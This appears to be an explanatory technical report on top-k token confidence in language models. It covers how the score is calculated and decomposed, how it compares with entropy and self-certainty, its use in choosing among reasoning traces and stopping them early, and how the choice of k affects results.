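# Top-k token confidence in language models: what it measures, and what it shows about reasoning and interventions

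## What does it mean for a language model to be confident in its next token?

Top-k token confidence measures how sharply a language model's prediction of the next token, or piece of text, favours a few candidates over the rest. Researchers take the k candidates that the model ranks highest at one position, average the logarithms of their probabilities and flip the sign. A high number usually means that one candidate holds nearly all the probability. Researchers mainly use the measure on reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, to guess with little computation which workings to trust. "Confidence" here is a technical term for the shape of a set of probabilities, and how closely that shape relates to being right is a contested empirical question.

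### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the network outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. The resulting next-token distribution is a list of positive numbers that sum to 1. The model usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

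The example below uses the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on the", an imaginary vocabulary of only five tokens, and invented numbers.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 4.64 | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| shelf | 3.10 | 0.15 | −1.90 | 0.043 | 0.210 |
| table | 2.70 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.019 | 0.172 |
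| floor | 1.78 | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.003 | 0.109 |
| roof | 0.39 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.0002 | 0.054 |

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 when the token is certain and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Researchers like it because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Logarithms also magnify differences between small probabilities. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the logarithm almost eight times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, so a measure that averages log-probabilities is very sensitive to tokens the model will almost never write.

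Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it, as the last two columns show. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the distribution's entropy, a standard measure of its spread, rises with temperature, and they note that the order of the candidates never changes. The top three tokens (k = 3) are therefore always "stove", "shelf" and "table", in that order, but any average of their log-probabilities depends on the temperature.

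The k in top-k token confidence is the number of candidate tokens included in the measurement. It need not equal the k used in sampling. Many samplers discard all but the k most probable tokens before drawing one, and many also apply a top-p rule, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), the makers of the Qwen3 models recommend a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95 for reasoning.

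### Three things that go by the name of confidence

The token produced has probability 0.04 if the sampler draws "floor" and 0.70 if it draws "stove". The average log-probability of the tokens produced in a text is the oldest and most common confidence score for language models. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that perplexity, the usual metric for language models, ranks texts in exactly the same order.

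Confidence can also refer to the shape of the whole distribution, which is fixed before a token is drawn. Entropy, top-k token confidence and self-certainty, which is the distance from a distribution that gives every token the same probability, all describe this shape. This is the sense that matters in the rest of this report. The literature does not always use the term carefully. For example, *TERMINATOR* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning early, describes top-k token confidence as gauging the uncertainty of a chosen token, though its formula does not depend on which token the model chose. It prefers this measure to the log-probability of the produced token because it considers the measure less noisy, which is plausible, since random sampling of the token does not affect it.

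A model can also state its certainty in words or as a percentage. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, forms a representation of confidence right after its answer and retrieves it when it has to give a rating. This representation explains substantial variation in the ratings beyond what token log-probabilities explain, so the ratings don't simply report the token probabilities. The main experiments suppressed written reasoning, so applying the result to long reasoning texts is an extrapolation.

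Whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal can depend on the text that comes before the answer when its probability is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only that text. Across five open models and four question sets, the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one was 0.568 when the probability was measured after a bare question and 0.757 when it was measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so it beat token probability only in the bare-question case. Some papers do not report which text they used.

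Different ways of estimating confidence can rank the same two reasoning models in opposite orders. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of reasoning steps with three estimates of internal confidence, one of which was top-k token confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over five datasets, top-k token confidence was higher for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (0.77) than for the larger QwQ-32B (0.69). The other two estimates were higher for QwQ-32B. One, which draws on the network's hidden states, was 0.81 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for the DeepSeek model. The other, which resamples each step and counts how often the model repeats itself, was 0.76 and 0.68. Differences in scale between the estimates can't explain the reversal, because each estimate applies the same scale to both models.

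### Traces and votes

A reasoning trace is one complete chain of working a model generates for a problem, together with its final answer. Because the model draws tokens at random, a second attempt at the same problem gives a different trace and perhaps a different answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many traces and returned the most common answer. With 40 traces per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Researchers call this majority voting, but Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in a footnote to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that it is a plurality rule, so the winning answer may have well under half the votes.

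Voting takes a lot of compute. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, from 68% to 82% on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, but required 511 additional traces per question and 100 million additional tokens. Voting also gives every trace equal weight, including those that went wrong early. A score that distinguished good traces from bad ones could save much of that compute or make better use of it.

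### What a useful score has to do

A confidence score can be judged on calibration and on discrimination, and it can do well on one but poorly on the other. A score is well calibrated if it matches actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. It discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the AUROC does not depend on calibration. For example, doubling every score does not change it.

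Top-k token confidence is not a probability and routinely takes values far above 1, so it can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated until it is converted into a probability of being right. It also doesn't inherit calibration from the token probabilities used to compute it. Mattei and Loureiro separate calibration in predicting the next token from calibration in answering questions. A model may be exactly right that "therefore" follows a given phrase nine times in ten, but that doesn't show whether the argument holds. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, do rather well on both kinds of calibration, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why their answers are calibrated in meaning when their training scored only tokens. But Mattei and Loureiro report that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning both damage this calibration,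 and reasoning models typically combine the two.

To help choose among traces for the same problem, a confidence score must discriminate within that problem, which means scoring correct traces higher than incorrect ones. Suppose a model produces four traces for one problem. The two correct traces score 14 and 11, and the two incorrect traces score 12 and 9. Of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace, the correct trace has the higher score in all but one, where 11 is compared with 12. The within-problem AUROC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) computes this number for each problem and then averages over problems.

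We compare answers within a single problem because, across problems, a score can separate right answers from wrong ones just by tracking difficulty. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated. If the two kinds of question are equally common and ties count as half a win, its AUROC over all the answers is 0.95. Within any single question, its AUROC is 0.5 because all the answers tie, and weighting a vote by the score gives the same result as an unweighted vote.

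A confidence score can be well calibrated yet barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four confidence methods on nine models. After a standard rescaling, a simple self-rating of 0 or 1 had the smallest calibration error, 0.005, but it favoured the correct answer in only 52.2% of pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer. P(True), which asks the model to judge its own answer and uses the probability of a positive verdict, had six times the calibration error but favoured the correct answer in 62.3% of pairs. On average, ten traces weighted by P(True) did as well as 18.6 traces in an unweighted vote, a 46% reduction in the number of traces. Ten traces weighted by the self-rating did only as well as 11.1, a 10% reduction.

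Within-problem AUROC can only be calculated on problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. In Mallappa's data, that left 31 of 200 competition problems and 96 of 300 grade-school ones. Estimates from so few problems have wide margins of error.

### Why researchers want a score that costs nothing

Few tasks outside benchmarks have answer keys. Zhao and colleagues point out that training on verified answers requires expert solutions in mathematics and thorough test suites in programming. A second model can grade the answers instead, but Kang and colleagues object that such reward models are often as large as the model they grade, become unreliable on unfamiliar material, and have weaknesses that the graded model can exploit. Voting needs neither a key nor a grader, but it requires many traces, and a program must be able to match their answers against each other, which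 rules out essays and most computer code.

Unlike self-rating, a score based on token probabilities needs no further prompt, because the model already computes them as it writes. This is a small advantage, since Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-rating adds only about 20 tokens of prompt and one token of reply. A bigger advantage is that token confidence is available at every position while the model is still writing the trace. However, people outside the company that runs a model may see only some of the probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API that returned the log-probability of each generated token and of at most five top candidates. These are enough for a top-k measure with a small k, but far too few for one that covers the whole vocabulary.

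Researchers were using output probabilities to measure confidence before reasoning models existed. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a classifier's highest probability to flag likely errors. Right answers tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, but the probabilities were misleading if taken literally. A network for reading handwritten digits gave random noise a confidence of 91%. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the answer probabilities of three early language models were poorly calibrated. When Wang and colleagues weighted votes by the length-adjusted probability of each trace, accuracy on the grade-school problems was 74.1%, slightly below the 74.4% from the plain vote. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning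 without Prompting*, had more success with the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens across the answer. Choosing traces by this gap gave 72% accuracy on 100 such problems, compared with 51% for length-adjusted likelihood. In February 2025 Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty, which uses the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, and in August 2025 Fu and colleagues introduced DeepConf, which scores traces by top-k token confidence over stretches of text.

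## How is top-k token confidence calculated, and what does the number measure?

At one position in a text, Fu and colleagues define top-k token confidence as

C_k = −(1/k) × [log P(1) + log P(2) + … + log P(k)]

Here P(1) is the probability of the most likely next token, P(2) is the probability of the second most likely, and so on down to rank k. In the kettle example with k = 3, the log-probabilities of "stove", "shelf" and "table" are −0.36, −1.90 and −2.30. Their average is −1.52, so C_3 is 1.52. Mallappa, *TERMINATOR* and the code that Fu and colleagues released all use k = 20. To score a whole trace, researchers average C_k over all its tokens or over stretches of it.

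### Why a dominant token gives a high score

A negative average log-probability usually measures surprise. Perplexity, for example, rises with the negative average log-probability of the tokens in a text, so high perplexity means that the model predicted the text badly. A high C_k instead indicates confidence, because most of the tokens in its average are ones the model did not write. Two invented distributions over five tokens, with k = 5, illustrate this.

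| Rank | Probability in A | −log | Probability in B | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average (C_5) | | 3.16 | | 1.94 |

A is the more concentrated prediction and has the higher score, even though its top token contributes only 0.11 to the sum, compared with 0.92 in B. Because that token takes 90% of the probability, only 10% is left for the other four. Small probabilities have large negative logarithms, so those four terms more than make up the difference.

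The sign of C_k is easy to get wrong. *AdaptEvolve* (2026), a paper on choosing between models for AI agents, states that high C_k means greater certainty but then calls the average of C_k over a text "global average uncertainty". The documentation for scorio, an open-source library for scoring and combining model outputs, warns that higher perplexity and entropy mean less certainty, unlike higher C_k, so their signs must be flipped before they are used as selection scores.

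The quantity e^(−C_k) is the geometric mean of the top k probabilities, which is about 0.042 for A and 0.143 for B. Real values of C_k are much higher than in these two examples. The code from Fu and colleagues stops a trace, by default, when its running average of C_k falls below 17. At a position that scores 17, the geometric mean of the top 20 probabilities is about one in 24 million. If the top token has nearly all the probability, the other nineteen have a geometric mean of about one in 59 million. So at the values used in practice, C_k mostly measures how improbable the top k tokens other than the first are.

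### Three parts of the score

C_k splits exactly into three parts. Let M be the total probability of the top k tokens, and let q(j) = P(j)/M be their probabilities after rescaling to sum to 1. Then log P(j) = log q(j) + log M, which gives

C_k = −(1/k) × Σ log q(j) − log M

The remaining average is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Let U be the uniform distribution that gives each of the top k tokens a probability of 1/k. The divergence is then the average over those tokens of log[(1/k)/q(j)], or

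KL(U ∥ q) = −log k − (1/k) × Σ log q(j)

Substituting this into the line above gives

C_k = log k + KL(U ∥ q) − log M

The first term, log k, depends only on the researcher's choice of k. The divergence measures how unevenly the top k tokens share their probability. The last term, −log M, is zero if the top k tokens hold all the probability, and grows as more probability goes to tokens outside the list. For A the sum is 1.61 + 1.55 + 0, and for B it is 1.61 + 0.33 + 0. In the kettle example with k = 3, "floor" and "roof" are outside the list and together hold 5% of the probability, and the sum is 1.10 + 0.37 + 0.05.

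Neither the divergence nor −log M can be negative, so C_k can't fall below log k, which is 3.0 for k = 20. It has no upper limit, because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. A probability of exactly zero would make the score infinite, and scorio raises an error if that occurs. This can happen when the probabilities are recorded after the sampler has set those of discarded candidates to zero.

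### What moves the score up

Each of the top k tokens has the same weight, however improbable it is. Suppose that in A the fifth token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the fourth token picks up the difference. This shifts less than one percentage point of probability between two tokens the model would almost never write, but C_5 rises from 3.16 to 3.95, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the gap between B and A. Entropy barely changes, falling from 0.44 to 0.43.

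The term −log M raises C_k when probability moves outside the top k, so a very uncertain model can score higher than a confident one. Suppose k = 20. If a model splits its probability evenly over 20 tokens, the score is correctly at its minimum of 3.0. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it is as uncertain as possible, but the score rises to 11.9. The divergence is still zero because the top 20 are still even, but they now hold only 20/150,000 of the probability, which adds 8.9. A model that gives 90% to one token and divides the rest evenly among nineteen others is much more certain, but scores only 5.0.

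Trained models rarely produce a distribution that flat, and 11.9 is still well below the threshold of 17, so a completely uncertain model would probably not be classed as confident. But C_k can rise either because the model prefers some of the top k tokens more sharply or because it puts more probability on tokens outside the top k, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) treats the tail more conventionally. Its features include the total probability of the top five tokens, as a sign of concentration, and the probability outside them, as a sign of risk, whereas probability outside the top k raises C_k.

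The score behaves the same way when one logit rises slightly and the rest stay fixed. Kang and colleagues work out the derivative for self-certainty, and the same steps work for C_k. Raising the logit of a token in the top k increases the score only if that token's probability is above 1/k, which is 0.05 for k = 20. Below that, the change makes the top-k probabilities more even and the score falls. Raising the logit of a token outside the top k always increases the score, until the token enters the top k.

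The formula doesn't account for whether the model's output is true, so a wrong digit gets the same score as a right one if the model assigns the same top-k probabilities in both cases. Because the score depends on k and on the probabilities of unlikely tokens, a rule for converting it into a chance of being right might hold only for one model and one kind of problem.

### How other measures rate the same predictions

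The table below adds a third invented distribution, T, which assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.4997, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001 to the five tokens that make up the whole vocabulary. The first two tokens are nearly tied, and the other three are almost ruled out.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | T | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_5 | −(1/5) Σ log P(j) | 3.16 | 1.94 | 5.80 | more confident |
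| Self-certainty | KL(U ∥ P) | 1.55 | 0.33 | 4.19 | more confident |
| Entropy | −Σ P(j) log P(j) | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.70 | less confident |
| Top-1 probability | P(1) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | more confident |
| Top-two margin | P(1) − P(2) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | more confident |
| Generated-token log-probability | log P(token drawn) | −0.11 to −4.61 | −0.92 to −3.00 | −0.69 to −9.21 | more confident |

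All the measures of shape rank A as more confident than B, but they disagree about T. C_5 and self-certainty rank T as easily the most confident of the three, entropy and top-1 probability place it between A and B, and the top-two margin ranks it as the least confident. Which ranking is best depends on what T's two tied tokens are. A tie between "so" and "hence" doesn't matter, since the model is uncertain only about wording, but a tie between "plus" and "minus" means it is uncertain which operation to use. None of these measures can distinguish the two cases, because they are calculated only from the probabilities.

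Entropy and C_k average the same logarithms with different weights. Entropy weights each logarithm by the token's own probability, so very unlikely candidates contribute little. C_k gives every ranked candidate a weight of 1/k. Over the whole vocabulary, this difference in weights corresponds to the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Entropy equals log V − KL(P ∥ U), where V is the vocabulary size, and self-certainty is KL(U ∥ P). *PRISM* (2026), a framework for training models without answer keys, calls self-certainty "mode-seeking" because of this order. The label is confusing because it normally describes the effect of minimising a divergence, and the training here maximises one.

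The generated token's log-probability, averaged over many draws from the same distribution, equals the negative of the entropy, so a single value is a very noisy estimate of entropy. Much of the noise averages out over thousands of tokens, but not over a short passage. Top-1 probability and the top-two margin don't have this noise and are easy to interpret, but they don't account for candidates below the first one or two. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses entropy, top-1 probability and the margin because each reflects a different guess about where a model's uncertainty would show. It also uses extremes as well as averages, such as the highest entropy in a response.

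Some researchers prefer a score between 0 and 1. *The First Token Knows* (2026) takes the 100 most probable candidates for the first meaningful token of an answer and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It then divides the entropy of these probabilities by log 100 and subtracts the result from 1. The score is 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token has all the probability. The same formula with five tokens gives 0.73 for A and 0.16 for B. These scores are easier to compare than C_k values, which have a minimum of log k and no maximum.

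### Self-certainty is the full-vocabulary version

If k covers the whole vocabulary, M is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The decomposition becomes C_V = log V + KL(U ∥ P), so C_V is self-certainty plus a constant, which is 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The constant doesn't affect which trace scores highest. Kang and colleagues note that a version of their measure without the constant is equivalent, and that version is C_V.

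Papers don't always distinguish top-k confidence from self-certainty. Fu and colleagues describe the average of C_k over a trace as "also termed self-certainty", and *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, does the same. To save computation, that study approximates the full distribution with the top 20 tokens. scorio has separate functions for the two measures, but its self-certainty function also uses only the top k tokens. It rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and returns KL(U ∥ q), the middle part of the decomposition. The documentation calls this a "biased but empirically monotone proxy" for self-certainty over the full distribution.

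When the top 20 tokens hold nearly all the probability, scorio's version differs from C_20 only by log 20, and the two rank traces almost identically. Self-certainty differs from C_20 much more because it averages over the full vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, the top 20 supply about 0.013% of the terms in that average, so nearly all of the score comes from tokens that would make no sense in context. Results for self-certainty therefore don't automatically apply to C_20. The two scores would move together if a peaked prediction lowered the probability of the whole tail at once. This may well happen, but it depends on the model and the formulas don't guarantee it.

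### Choosing answers by self-certainty

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty as a way to pick the best of N responses. They drew up to 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at a temperature of 0.6. They discarded responses with no readable answer and averaged the main results over five repetitions. As a baseline, they took the first usable answer. The table gives accuracy in percent at the largest number of responses tested, 32 for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the other benchmarks.

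| Method | LiveBench-Math (recent problems) | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH (competition problems) | CRUXEval-O (predicting program output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.32 | 87.81 | 51.96 | 45.10 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
| Majority voting | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

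Self-certainty carries some information about correctness, and more than perplexity does, but it performs worse than counting votes. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two in a scheme based on the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. They rank the N responses by self-certainty, and the response at rank r casts (N − r + 1)^p votes for its answer. With p = 0 this is majority voting, and as p grows the top-ranked response dominates. The last row of the table uses p = 1.2.

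They illustrate the scheme with six responses to a problem about the price of 16 glasses, whose correct answer is 64 dollars. The most self-certain response gives 12.5, the next two give 64 and the last three give 50. Choosing by self-certainty alone therefore selects 12.5, and majority voting selects 50. With p = 1, the answer 64 gets 5 + 4 = 9 votes and the other two answers get 6 each, so the scheme selects the correct answer.

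Adding self-certainty to the vote improves accuracy only slightly over whole benchmarks. The weighted vote averaged 56.51% across all eight combinations of benchmark and sample size, compared with 56.15% for the plain vote. A process reward model, which is a separate model trained to grade each step of a solution, did much better on the grade-school problems, scoring 95.15% with 64 responses, but it scored below the plain vote on program output, at 48.61%.

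Using the scores directly instead of the ranks can reduce accuracy as the number of responses grows. When Kang and colleagues chose the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty, accuracy on MATH fell from 46.92% with 8 responses to 32.94% with 64. A larger sample contains more odd responses with very high scores, and one such response can be enough to select an answer that appears only once.

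A reasoning model showed the same pattern. In a single trial with 64 responses per problem from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on medium-difficulty MATH problems was 84.08% with self-certainty alone, 87.62% with the plain vote and 88.06% with the best weighted vote. Self-certainty is most useful where voting is impossible, as with most computer code. Choosing among 64 programs by self-certainty raised Llama's accuracy on a set of programming tasks from 18.14% for a random sample to 21.90%.

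*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies the same measure to individual reasoning steps. The method samples several possible next steps and keeps the one with the highest average self-certainty. In several of the Qwen and Llama models tested, it equalled or beat majority voting while using a similar number of tokens.

### Why measure distance from a uniform distribution?

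Kang and colleagues start from the intuition that a uniform distribution represents total uncertainty, so confidence should be measured as distance from it. Entropy also measures distance from uniform, so this intuition doesn't determine which measure to use. Their experiments give a stronger reason to use self-certainty. They compared it with entropy, perplexity and two other measures on LiveBench-Math, and only self-certainty's accuracy kept improving as the number of responses rose to 32 and 64. The others levelled off or declined after 16.

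They offer two explanations. First, the other measures tended to give longer responses higher confidence, while self-certainty was nearly unrelated to length. Mallappa later found that average C_20 falls with length on grade-school problems, so this advantage may not extend to the top-k version. Second, perplexity tended to favour responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself, while self-certainty gave these responses low scores. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its tokens get high probabilities.

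Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for self-certainty. Training usually raises the log-probability of some desired token, and they prove that a small step of this kind raises self-certainty exactly when the token's probability is greater than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. The most probable token always meets this condition unless the distribution is completely flat or completely certain, so training a model on tokens it already gives high probability tends to raise its self-certainty. This is a reasonable property for a confidence measure, but negative entropy also rises when the target is the most probable token, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer either measure.

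They also tried replacing the uniform distribution with the frequencies of tokens in the model's answers to MATH training problems, which account for the model using some tokens more often than others. Accuracy on MATH with 64 responses hardly changed (from 56.46% to 56.78%), but accuracy on grade-school problems dropped from 88.55% to 86.35%. They kept the uniform distribution because it doesn't depend on the kind of text.

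The evidence for preferring self-certainty to other measures is weakest when the scores only weight votes. On the hardest MATH problems, the best weighted vote reached 39.43% with self-certainty, 39.35% with the sum of squared probabilities and 39.12% with entropy, compared with 37.99% for the plain vote. The gap between the top two is about one problem in a set of some 1,300, from a single trial. With p = 0.5, both of the other measures beat self-certainty. I read this as evidence that the shape of the distribution contains a usable signal, but it is weak evidence about which formula extracts that signal best.

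### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

If high self-certainty goes with right answers, a model might learn to reason better by maximising it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Intuitor, a method that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those with above-average self-certainty, without using answer keys. After a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on MATH problems, its accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% from training with answer keys. Its accuracy on a separate programming benchmark rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training with answer keys.

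In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding self-certainty, low entropy or high generated-token log-probability lowers the model's entropy. The three rewards therefore push training in the same general direction, even though the measures can rank individual predictions differently. In their experiments, accuracy generally improved for about the first 20 updates and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following the required answer format. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer as training went on. These words often mark a change of direction in the reasoning and tend to appear where entropy is high.

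*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. In training runs on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero.

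## How much does the result depend on k?

The choice of k can change which of two next-token predictions gets the higher score, and at k = 1 a high score means doubt instead of confidence. The effect of k is less clear after averaging over thousands of tokens, because no published study appears to have compared several values of k for C_k itself. Most papers use k = 20, which is also the maximum number of candidates that many servers return.

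### At k = 1 the sign reverses

With k = 1, the formula becomes C_1 = −log P(1), the surprise of the most likely token. C_1 is 0.01 when that token has a probability of 0.99 and 2.30 when it has a probability of 0.10, so a high C_1 means that the model is unsure. At larger k, high scores come from the improbable tokens ranked below the first, which are not included in the average at k = 1. Only the −log M term remains in the decomposition of C_k.

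The problem shrinks gradually as k grows, because raising a top-k token's logit increases C_k only if the token's probability exceeds 1/k. No probability exceeds 1, so at k = 1 raising the most likely token's logit always lowers the score. At k = 2 the threshold is 0.5, so C_2 falls when the most likely token rises from 0.30 to 0.35 at the expense of all the other tokens. At k = 5 the threshold is 0.2, so the same change raises C_5. Very small values of k are therefore unreliable where a model spreads its probability widely, which is a good reason to use a larger k.

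### How k can reverse a ranking

Larger values of k have a different problem, which two invented predictions over ten tokens illustrate. In X, two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.39, and the other eight have 0.00125 each. In Y, one token has 0.80 and the other nine have about 0.0222 each.

| k | C_k for X | C_k for Y | Prediction rated more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.22 | Y (a low score means confidence) |
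| 2 | 0.73 | 2.01 | Y |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.61 | X |
| 5 | 4.30 | 3.09 | X |
| 10 | 5.49 | 3.45 | X |

At k = 2, the score depends mostly on the runner-up. Y scores higher because its runner-up is much less probable than X's. At k = 10, the eight unlikely tokens in X hold 1% of the probability but supply 97% of the score. X now scores higher because those eight tokens have lower probabilities than the nine unlikely tokens in Y. Neither ranking is simply wrong, since Y has the more probable top token but X has the lower entropy (0.74 against 0.94).

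In a real prediction, the lowest-ranked candidates can be irrelevant to the text. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper on choosing which tokens a sampler should keep, lists a model's top 13 candidates for continuing "The capital of France is" and omits the rest, partly because they are noise. C_20 would include seven of those noise tokens and give them 35% of the weight.

The usual justification for k = 20 is that the top 20 tokens hold nearly all the probability. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), a paper on detecting false or unsupported output, measured this share at 95–99.7% across 12 models. That is a good reason to compute entropy from 20 tokens, because the missing ones would add little, but a much weaker reason to use C_20. A high share makes −log M small, at most about 0.05 here, but it doesn't justify counting the twentieth token as much as the first. In the same 12 models, the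 top five tokens held 88–98% of the probability, so ranks 6 to 20 shared at most 12%, yet they get 75% of the weight in C_20.

A large k could still work well in practice, though only experiments can settle whether it does. If the probabilities of all the low-ranked tokens fall whenever a model becomes more confident, then they all carry the same signal, and averaging them might reduce noise.

Values of C_k at different k are not comparable. Each additional candidate is no more probable than the ones before it, so its term is at least as large as the current average, and C_k can only rise or stay level as k grows. This is easy to overlook in the stopping code from Fu and colleagues, which averages over however many candidates the server returns but keeps its default threshold at 17. A user who requests five candidates instead of 20 therefore lowers nearly every score and may stop many more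 traces.

### What experiments have varied k?

Fu and colleagues did not vary k, though they did vary the consensus threshold, the number of warm-up traces, the share of traces kept and the method of averaging over a trace. Mallappa, Gani and colleagues, and *TERMINATOR* each used a single value of k. The closest evidence comes from two studies of related quantities.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, stopped a model's reasoning early when its average entropy was low. They took the top k log-probabilities at each position, rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 and computed the entropy in bits. They compared k = 5, 10, 15 and 20 using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They measured the separation between right and wrong answers with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard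 deviation. It rose from 0.574 at k = 5 to 0.600 at k = 20. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, both values correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66. Token savings stayed between 37.4% and 37.9%, and accuracy on the questions that stopped early stayed between 79.7% and 80.0%.

The choice of k hardly mattered in this test of top-k entropy, but the result doesn't carry over to C_k, because C_20 gives ranks 6 to 20 three-quarters of its weight, while entropy gives them very little.

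The paper's figures also suggest that other details matter more than k. Its main results give a d of 0.73 for the same model, questions and k = 20, presumably from a different run. That is 0.13 higher than the d in the comparison of k values, a gap five times as large as the one between k = 5 and k = 20. Even for entropy, the threshold has to change with k. Right answers averaged 0.685 bits at k = 5 and 0.884 at k = 20, while wrong answers averaged 0.763 at k = 5. A threshold set from the right answers at k = 20 would accept a typical wrong answer at k = 5.

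Shapiro and colleagues used about 60,000 labelled responses to train a small neural network to detect faulty responses from the sequence of top-k log-probabilities. They varied k for a detector that used log-probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B. The table gives the overall macro-F1, which is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms; a perfect detector scores 1.

| k | Probability held by the top k (12 models) | Detector's macro-F1 |
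|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 0.593 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.658 |
| 15 | 94–99% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.670 |

More than half of the improvement came between k = 1 and k = 5, and only 0.012 came after k = 10. The lower ranks seem to carry some information. But unlike C_k, the network learns the size and sign of each rank's weight, so it works even at k = 1. One of the network's extra inputs was the average of the top 20 log-probabilities, which is C_20 with the sign flipped. Adding it to the raw log-probabilities raised the overall score only from 0.616 to 0.618, which is unsurprising because the network could already compute the average from them.

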